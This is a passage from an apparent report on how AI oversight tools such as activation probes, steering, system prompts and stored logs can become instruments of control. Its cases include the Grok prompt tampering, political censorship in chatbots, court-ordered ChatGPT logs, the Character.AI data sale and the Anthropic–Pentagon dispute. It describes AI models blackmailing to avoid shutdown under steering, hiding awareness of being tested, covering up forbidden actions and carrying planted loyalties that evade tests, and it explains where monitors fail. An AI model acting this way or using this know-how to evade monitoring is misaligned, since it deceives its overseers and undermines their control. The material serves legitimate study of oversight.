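(h + a·v)·v = h·v + a.

Anyone who knows v and can edit the activations can therefore set the score to any value c by choosing a = c − h·v. This is how a detector can become a means of control, but it supplies only the direction v. Someone who only sees the score of 3 on a dashboard can't change anything, and neither can someone who knows v but can't edit the model's activations while it runs.

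Researchers often find v by comparing average activations across two sets of examples. If friendly answers average (4, 1) and unfriendly ones average (2, 1), the difference is (2, 0), and scaling that to length 1 gives v = (1, 0).

But a higher score doesn't guarantee a friendlier answer. Suppose friendliness depends only on the second number. In ordinary conversations the second number is always a third of the first, as in (3, 1), so a probe that reads the first number predicts friendliness perfectly. Steering along v changes only the first number, so the answer stays the same, just as heating a thermometer raises its reading without warming the room. More generally, if the behaviour depends on w·h for some other direction w, steering along v changes w·h by a × (w·v), which is zero when w and v are at right angles.

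Steering too hard causes a different problem. Adding 20 times v to (3, 1) gives (23, 1). The second number, which here stands for all the other information in h, goes from about a third of the length of h to about a twenty-third. Models typically rescale their activations before the next step, which shrinks the second number, so information such as the subject of the conversation can almost disappear.

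### Fifty behaviours in one model

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions of this kind for character traits. They used the vectors both to monitor and to alter traits in language models, focusing on traits that matter for safety, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used the same method for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta publishes. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts meant to bring it out and five meant to produce the opposite or something neutral. They paired every prompt with 20 questions and recorded the activations at one layer about halfway through the model. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts gave them a direction for the behaviour.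 They then added multiples of this direction to the model's activations while it answered test questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. For comparison, they also prompted the model to behave that way.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
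| Misalignment, such as deception or power seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

For formatting habits, the fifth type, steering could produce double spacing, but it was often worse than a plain request at producing capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge. Adding a Marie Curie direction changes the style of the answer but doesn't bring in facts about her life. This conclusion is plausible, but another experiment in the same paper fits it less well. When they varied the steering strength, personas reached higher peak scores than personality traits. Public figures came last in both experiments, so that result looks more reliable.

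Steering also made answers much less relevant and coherent. Their average score for relevance to the question was 44, against about 80 for prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49. As the steering strength increased, the behaviour became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout, much as the example of (23, 1) would suggest. Users would notice such a large drop in relevance.

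Bas and Novak worried most about the misalignment scores, because these imply that somebody with access to a model's activations could bring out dangerous behaviour without retraining it. For hallucination, steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting. But across all the misalignment behaviours, it beat a plain written instruction to the same model by only about two points, so an operator who wanted a deceptive chatbot could get most of the same effect with a written instruction.

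These results come from one layer of one small model, and larger models might behave differently. The AI judge may also score a caricature higher than a subtle, more realistic change. Earlier, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that many behaviours didn't respond to steering at any layer or strength, and that for some concepts the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

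AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested methods for detecting concepts in a model and methods for steering it, and found that the best methods for the two jobs differ. A company that has chosen the best available detector therefore doesn't necessarily have the best steering method.

Bas and Novak found something similar when they checked whether a direction that separates its examples widely also steers well. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation was close to zero (−0.045). With 50 data points, a weak relationship is still possible (the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24), but a strong one is unlikely.

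Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of why this happens. The research concerns features, which are automatically discovered directions that respond to a recognisable concept. When the team asked a model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" became active. They responded to similar text and promoted similar words, so they looked interchangeable. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other changed nothing.

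The second feature concerned green as a colour code in web design. When the team asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue. Both features could therefore be used to change the model's behaviour, but they affected different behaviours, and observing when they became active wasn't enough to tell which behaviour each one affected.

The team then tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could pick out the feature that worked for steering from groups of three to five similar ones. A score of 0 means always ranking the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With the usual descriptions of each feature, Opus scored 0.446, hardly better than guessing. Telling Opus which later features each one feeds into improved the score to 0.355. The test covered only ten groups, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments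 that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

A further test involved a more serious behaviour, blackmail. In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. The team strengthened several features related to desperation, and one of them made the model resort to blackmail. The others did not, apparently because they concerned discussing desperation rather than acting on it.

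The gap between detecting and steering protects a model less than it might seem to, because someone with write access and five candidate features can try all five. The gap protects only against people who can read the model's activations but can't edit them, and they couldn't have steered the model anyway.

These experiments also give safety teams a good reason to want write access to a model's activations. Anthropic used steering to learn which of the desperation features was worth monitoring. A team that could only read activations might have spent its effort monitoring a feature that rises whenever a user mentions a sad novel. A rule against changing activations would probably make overseers worse at monitoring, at least if it applied while they were developing a monitor. Enforcing the rule only on the live service would do much less harm.

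Steering may also become easier to set up. Most detectors and steering directions need training or labelled examples, but Shone and Dunlap chose individual neurons using automated descriptions of what makes them fire and what they add to the model's output. A neuron of the type they studied adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, multiplied by how strongly it fires, so the same neuron can be used for both detection and steering. Someone who wanted to repurpose a hook might be able to search for a suitable neuron instead of collecting thousands of examples, if they could accept a weaker detector.

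### Steering with less damage

Steering can damage a model's answers, which makes it less useful for controlling a popular chatbot, but newer methods reduce the damage. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most steering methods change the activations at every token. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) instead steered each token with probability p. Most of the team work at Vanguard, an investment company, so interest in steering extends beyond AI laboratories.

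They tried to make two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, less toxic, and separately to make them sound more fearful or sadder. At p = 0.5, steering Llama achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that steering every token did. Shifting Llama's emotional tone required a higher p, with over 75% of the full effect achieved by p = 0.7. In fluency tests on Gemma, the text generally became less natural and more repetitive as the share of steered tokens rose.

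Steering at only some of the tokens also beat a carefully written prompt in five of the six combinations of model and task. Steering did better here than in Bas and Novak's tests of the same Llama model, perhaps because toxicity and emotions are closer to dispositions than to knowledge. Eshraghi and colleagues measured success with automatic classifiers and no human readers. They also found that the best strength tends to rise as p falls, so an operator who halves the number of steered tokens will probably have to increase the strength to get the best results.

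They acknowledge that the method could work in reverse and make a model more toxic. It could presumably also make covert steering harder to notice, because fluent text gives users less reason to suspect it. None of these experiments tested whether users can detect the steering.

### Directions that govern political censorship

The fear that oversight hooks will inevitably become control hooks is more about control over what a model will discuss than control over its mood. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction governed refusal in openly available models. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, extended this work to political censorship. They use "censorship" for any training that stops a model from producing what its trainers don't want, and they point out that people's values determine whether they call a restriction safety or censorship.

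Cyberey and Evans found a direction running from compliance to refusal in each of eight openly available chat models. The position of a prompt along this direction correlated reasonably well with whether the model refused it, so the direction could be used to detect refusal. It could also be used to control refusal. Before steering, the models' average probability of refusing ordinary, harmless instructions was at most 3%. When they pushed the activations towards refusal, it rose to at least 93% in six of the models, and to 69% and 47% in the other two. Pushing the other way made the models refuse less.

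A censor would want a chatbot to refuse only on certain subjects, and combining a probe with steering could do this. If v is a direction for the forbidden subject and r the direction for refusal, the software replaces h with h + a·r only when h·v is above some threshold. Lee and colleagues (2025) developed this kind of context-dependent steering. A safety team could use it to make a model refuse requests about nerve agents, and a government could use the same software with a different v to make it refuse questions about a massacre.

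The condition could also depend on who is asking. Cyberey and Evans imagine a company that steers its model towards refusal for children and towards compliance for business customers under contract, much as search engines offer different safety settings. That seems reasonable, but the company could also use this to give journalists worse answers. The journalists would have trouble finding out because each user sees only their own answers.

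For political content, Cyberey and Evans studied three small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used 1,455 prompts that researchers thought the Chinese Communist Party would object to, 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The largest of the three models gave these results:

| Type of prompt | Refused | Skipped its written reasoning |
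|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive | 44% | 75% |
| Harmful | 26% | 3% |
| Harmless | 2% | 2% |

The other two models showed the same pattern. Depending on the model, 33% to 44% of the answers to sensitive prompts came without reasoning but weren't refusals, and these answers often followed the Chinese government's line. Counting only refusals would miss this kind of censorship.

Cyberey and Evans suggest that the developer put more effort into blocking political content than dangerous content. The refusal rates are weak evidence, because whoever compiled the sensitive prompts picked ones that Chinese models were likely to censor. One of the two collections came from questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, and all three models studied were built on Qwen. The skipped reasoning is more convincing, because nobody chose the prompts to elicit it and it hardly ever happened with harmful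 prompts.

They then found a direction for skipping the reasoning in the middle-sized model. It was a better detector than the refusal direction, and steering along it made the model skip its reasoning more or less often. In one example, the model repeated Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China before steering. With moderate steering it reasoned first and called the matter complex, and with stronger steering it described Taiwan as an independent nation. In another example, it listed reasons the Tiananmen Square killings are taboo in China, including government censorship.

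So the model had kept knowledge that its training taught it not to share. Shone and Dunlap report a similar result for "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous facts. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the facts instead of removing them. A censor who relies on training alone may therefore leave the material available to anyone who can access the model's activations.

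These results show that steering can make a small open model discuss or avoid a subject, but not that it can make a model argue for whatever its operator chooses. The changed answer about Taiwan is a single example, and it was a side effect of letting the model reason. Steering did badly with public figures, so it would probably be a poor way to insert particular false claims, though it might work better for general attitudes, such as deference or suspicion.

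The censorship in these models also came from training, and DeepSeek didn't need a steering hook to impose it. This fits the earlier point that a hook adds little to what a developer can do by retraining. Outsiders used steering to expose and loosen the censorship, and Cyberey and Evans expect that both dissidents and criminals could use steering the same way.

### Who can reach the activations

Every one of these experiments required access that ordinary chatbot users don't have.

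| Work | Models | Access it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | Weights, which anyone can download |
| Cyberey and Evans | Eight chat models and three reasoning models | Weights, which anyone can download |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B | Downloadable weights and a separate tool trained to find features |
| Shone and Dunlap | Open models | Weights, which anyone can download |
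| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, in the blackmail test | Internal access at the company |

A user of a hosted chatbot sends and receives text, and normally can't read or change the model's activations. Eshraghi and colleagues say their method therefore doesn't enable new attacks on hosted models. The people who could steer a hosted model are the provider's staff and any intruder who gets into the software that runs it.

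Anyone with a suitable computer can do all of this to a model with open weights, but mainly to their own copy. A student who steers a model on a laptop has no power over other people, but could gain some by putting the steered model on a website and presenting it as the original. Bas and Novak think developers should secure both the weights and any interface to the activations, though nobody can secure weights that a company has already published.

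Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released the code for translating activations into text, along with ready-to-use versions for popular open models. Half of that tool turns text back into activations, so people who download it to read a model also get much of what they need to steer it. A provider that hosts a model can allow reading without steering, for instance through an interface that returns scores and accepts no edits. None of the experiments in the table tampered with a service that had real users, so although they show what someone with access could do, we can't use them to estimate how often it will happen.

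### Monitors that companies already use

Judging by their publications, companies started using methods that read a model's internal states before methods that steer them. OpenAI's internal monitoring starts with activation probes, and the company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

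But the explanations from that tool can be wrong. Its training rewards text that lets the other half of the tool reconstruct the activations, and doesn't directly reward text that is true or easy to understand. The explanations became more informative as training went on, and the team checked its main findings by other methods, but a busy reviewer who gets an alert may not have time to do that. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

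Recent models have increased the demand for internal monitors. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

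Lindsey says methods of monitoring activations aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard, though they can catch problems that reading a model's output would miss.

Unreliable monitors also affect the people whose conversations they check. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that ten conversations in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag nine dangerous conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. To find the nine, a company would have to send all the flagged conversations to a second check, by another model or by people, and each further check gives somebody else a reason to have access. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would flag only about 100 innocent conversations, but its greater accuracy would also help anyone who used it to target the wrong people.

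## Hidden instructions and stored conversations in commercial chatbots

Steering a model's internal states takes skill and unusual access, but chatbot providers can also rewrite the system prompt and read the conversations they store. These two hooks are much simpler, and providers have used them on real customers for years.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network, so many people see the results when its instructions go wrong, as they did repeatedly in 2025.

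In February, X users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI let users view the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee used to work at OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change. xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

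If this account is right, nobody ordered the change, but one employee could still use a single sentence to shield the company's owner from criticism. The instruction nearly meets Ball and Hackemann's private-interests test for misuse, falling short mainly because users could see it and complain.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt that Grok used on X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. SpaceDaily notes that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". Grok told one user that xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Chatbots' accounts of their own instructions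 are unreliable, but xAI then confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

xAI said someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company didn't name the person or say what had happened to the staff involved. It promised extra checks on prompt changes and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also posted Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, The Decoder (2025) reported.

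In July the cause was apparently an accident. Late on 7 July a software update restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Dataconomy quotes two of them, to "tell it like it is" and to "reflect the tone and context of the post" Grok was answering, and some of those posts were extremist. Grok made antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI froze Grok's account, apologised, removed the faulty code and published the new prompt.

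According to Maginative, Musk said he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the underlying model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Anyone with permission can use the system prompt as a hook, but they can't be sure what it will do.

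A model can also favour its owner without being told to. Later in July, xAI found that when users asked the new Grok 4 "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject so that it could agree with them. Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation on his blog (Willison (2025)). xAI dealt with this by changing the prompt, so in this case the hook reduced the owner's influence over the answers.

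At most two of these incidents, in February and May, look like someone using the system prompt to impose a political view. Both showed that a few people are enough to do this. Reviewers missed the first change, and three months later somebody bypassed them to make the second. This is a poor record, but it covers only one company over a few months, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate it to the whole industry.

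It is more worrying that the February and May incidents came to light through carelessness. Anyone could read the February instruction, and in May Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball. A more careful person would have hidden the instruction and limited it to questions about South Africa, where a slanted answer wouldn't stand out. Publishing the system prompt makes such an instruction harder to hide, but outsiders can't easily check that the published text is everything the model receives. The July instructions came in through separate software, after xAI had promised to publish its prompts.

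### Political censorship in Chinese chatbots

In China the state openly requires control over what chatbots say. Companies must register a generative AI service with the internet regulator before they launch it to the public. By November 2025, they had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

Cyberey and Evans looked for censorship inside models, while Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured it in the answers that nine models gave to 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it banned the whole site. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and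 DeepSeek). The other five were two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and three OpenAI models.

The Chinese models refused to answer between 30% and 60% of the time, and the others between 0% and 3%, by CEIAS's summary of the results. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. If refusals had nothing to do with a model's country of origin, the four Chinese models would take the top four places out of nine only once in 126 times. (This slightly overstates the evidence, because models from the same company tend to behave alike.)

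Pan and Xu also asked less sensitive questions, to test whether Chinese models refuse more often for reasons other than politics, such as weaker technology or a more cautious market. The gap shrank, which suggests that politics explains at least part of it. A model that was just worse at answering would presumably do badly on both sets.

The percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations, because Pan and Xu chose questions on subjects the government was known to censor. They compiled the questions in June 2023, and newer models have replaced most of those they tested. Refusals are also an imperfect measure of censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked chatbots about political figures, sometimes counted a refusal when a model just said it didn't know the person. That study also found that two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often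 when asked in Russian, so the pattern probably isn't unique to China.

Pan and Xu's results show that a government with power over which chatbots launch can get them to avoid the subjects it likes least. They are weaker evidence on whether oversight turns into control, because political control was one of the Chinese system's aims from the start. A country that began registering chatbots purely for safety and later added political requirements would be better evidence of such a change.

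Governments may also influence chatbots without a hook. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that Chinese state media affects Western models through their training data, though the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated those models.

### OpenAI's logs and the New York Times

When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to look for evidence in ChatGPT's output. In May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all the output it would otherwise delete.

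The order covered people with free accounts and most paid ones, as well as many businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It applied even to conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order didn't cover the company's products for large organisations and universities. It also didn't affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers.

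OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved, apart from European users' data. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can see this material. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) adds that OpenAI had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts that it and the news outlets had agreed on.

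The publishers separately asked for a sample of older conversations, and Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers and produce only those. Wang rejected this, and in January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision and dismissed the company's privacy argument, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people's conversations, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to run the search.

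Users had some protection. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and the sample was no more than about 0.2% of the tens of billions of logs that Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) says it keeps. But removing a name doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because someone who asks about a rare illness and mentions their village and job may still be easy to identify.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, bringing the total to 108 million. These 88 million dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. OpenAI had only "recently discovered" them, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). The two sides had not yet agreed on the privacy terms.

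This is compelled use, and few users can have expected it when they typed their questions. But it is a strange example of control, because the publishers want to know what OpenAI's model did rather than what its users did. One could even call it oversight of OpenAI. That oversight reduces the users' privacy, and they had no practical way to refuse it.

### Police requests for prompts

In October 2025 *Forbes* reported on what it described as the first known US federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. A suspected administrator of child abuse websites had told an undercover agent that he or she used ChatGPT, and had shared a couple of harmless prompts. Investigators then obtained a warrant for OpenAI's information about whoever had typed them.

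Most people would probably support this use of the logs. However, police used the warrant to identify a person from the words they had typed, and the same procedure would work just as well against someone who asked how to organise a banned protest. Its safety depends on the judge who signs the warrant and the law the judge applies. A single case doesn't establish how often police make such requests or how many of them are improper.

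### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company that fails can also sell its users' stored conversations. Character.AI let people hold long conversations with fictional characters and stored every exchange. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and a legal claim from Disney. Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive and arranged to license some of its technology, which left user data as the main asset for creditors, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

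Character.AI put its platform up for auction, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the proposed terms. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes their objections. Users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists and doctors, and each chat was linked to a profile and an internet address. Under those terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data on request, and could resell the data.

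Character.AI had promised in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The chatbot also told users who asked that their conversations were confidential, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The department called the policy "ambiguous" because other parts of it suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories.

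The attorneys general also objected to the lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. The contract named no investors. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bid (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). North Carolina's attorney general says the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale of user data (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*).

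On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company denies in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will run the service and that the chats are moving so that people can keep using their accounts. The deal excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

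Character.AI has a point about continuity, since users can't continue a two-year conversation unless the new owner has it. Excluding minors also answers one of the main objections, although it presumably misses teenagers who lied about their age. But the announcement offers only the buyer's commitment to high privacy standards, and users have already seen the last company's promise fail. A binding limit on use and resale would protect them better.

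The data for sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Unlike the chats, the scores exist only because users were being monitored. Depending on what the scores measure, they could help a new owner protect vulnerable people or find those easiest to exploit.

### The case for keeping logs

Providers can't investigate misuse without some record of it. Anthropic, for example, could report the business customer behind the child abuse violations only because it had kept evidence of them.

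Records also make an inaccurate monitor much more useful. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations, as in the earlier example, a customer with 1,000 innocent conversations would get about ten flags, and almost never more than 25, so a customer with 200 flags is worth investigating. That customer may still be innocent, such as a security researcher whose legitimate work keeps setting off the monitor. Without records of earlier conversations, the monitor would miss this pattern.

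People outside the company may need the logs too. A family that sues over a teenager's death has to show what the chatbot said, and a provider that deleted its logs immediately would be deleting the evidence against it.

None of this requires keeping every conversation for years. A provider needs only an account number and a tally to count flags, and it could save the full text of flagged conversations while deleting the rest. If traffic is steady, a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days holds less than 3% as much text as one that keeps them for three years, so a thief, a court or a buyer would get far less. But investigators sometimes learn what to look for only after the provider has deleted the evidence.

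### Business access and safety access

These cases are good evidence that people use access for purposes beyond the original one, but weaker evidence about oversight hooks. A company needs a system prompt to tell its chatbot what product it is part of, and it stores conversations so that customers can return to them. Even if xAI, OpenAI and Character.AI had never employed anyone to work on safety, an employee could still have altered Grok's instructions, the publishers could still have demanded logs, and creditors would still have wanted to sell the chats.

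Safety work does add to the risk, by producing new records about people, such as Character.AI's risk scores, and by giving companies a reason to keep conversations longer. OpenAI's policy of erasing deleted chats within 30 days has an exception for "legal or security reasons". These additions show what safety hooks contribute, because banning safety monitoring would leave the rest of the access in place.

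The cases also became known in unusual ways. Grok's embarrassing output was public, and court proceedings exposed the disputes over OpenAI's and Character.AI's logs. An employee who quietly read a former partner's chats would leave no such public evidence. The NSA's experience suggests that some employees with this kind of access will do so. But chatbot providers don't appear to publish anything like the Justice Department's reviews of FBI searches, so there is no way to tell how often it happens.

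## Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government

In 2026 the US government clashed twice with Anthropic over who controls the company's Claude models. In March the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain, partly because it thought Anthropic's safety restrictions gave the company power over military operations. In June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. Like the fights over chatbot logs, these disputes were about powers that an AI company has even if it never builds an oversight hook, in this case the powers to train its models and close accounts.

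### How two contract terms became a national security dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025. It gets Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system might identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

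Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. The Pentagon accepted the terms at first. While they applied, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

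Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave practical reasons as well as moral ones. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written for. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a private company shouldn't add limits of its own. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that "operational control" belongs to the president and the department. This argument is serious because a commander who relies on a tool in combat needs to know that it will work, and voters can't remove a software executive who makes a bad decision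 about a war.

An incident in January made the Pentagon more suspicious. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence software company Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials wondered whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

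On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

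Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, though he wanted the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

The formal determination, dated 3 March, relied on two laws, Section 3252 (2010) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, the Pentagon's chief negotiator was still emailing Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

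### The "operational veto"

That negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation. He argued that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". The phrase could refer to several different powers. Anthropic might:

- withhold permission under its contract
- turn off or change the model during an operation
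- train the model to refuse certain tasks before handing it over
- supply a later version with hidden changes

Anthropic had a weak contractual veto over two kinds of use. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, so it would have had to learn of a violation from somebody else. Michael said that Anthropic wanted more than this, and that its leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a role in approving operations. If Michael is right, the call was a way to relax a ban, but officers would understandably not want to phone a supplier in the middle of a fight.

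Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once Claude is in the Pentagon's classified systems, the company cannot access the model or see how it is used, and has no technical means to disable or alter it. Anthropic says it also cannot reach any "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" there.

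Claude Gov contains a small monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. The monitor is still an oversight hook, but presumably only the Pentagon and its contractors can read the scores.

The government offered no evidence against this and changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

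The risk from new versions is harder to dismiss. The weights in the Pentagon's systems stay fixed, so Anthropic can change Claude's behaviour only by training a replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before anyone uses it, and could discover ordinary refusals then. If Claude refused none of 3,000 realistic prompts, for example, they could be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of the same kind, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05.

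Such a test would probably miss a restriction that applied only in rare circumstances. The government's lawyers feared that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to suit its own moral views. This is technically plausible, since black-box tests mostly missed the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted. A model that quietly did worse work on one kind of mission might be just as hard to catch.

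But any supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining argument was its distrust of Anthropic. Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then secretly undermined them, instead of arguing in public for months. That reply is persuasive about Anthropic's intentions in early 2026 but weaker about the future, because the Pentagon would depend on many later versions of Claude and on whoever ran the company by then.

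### Two courts, two answers

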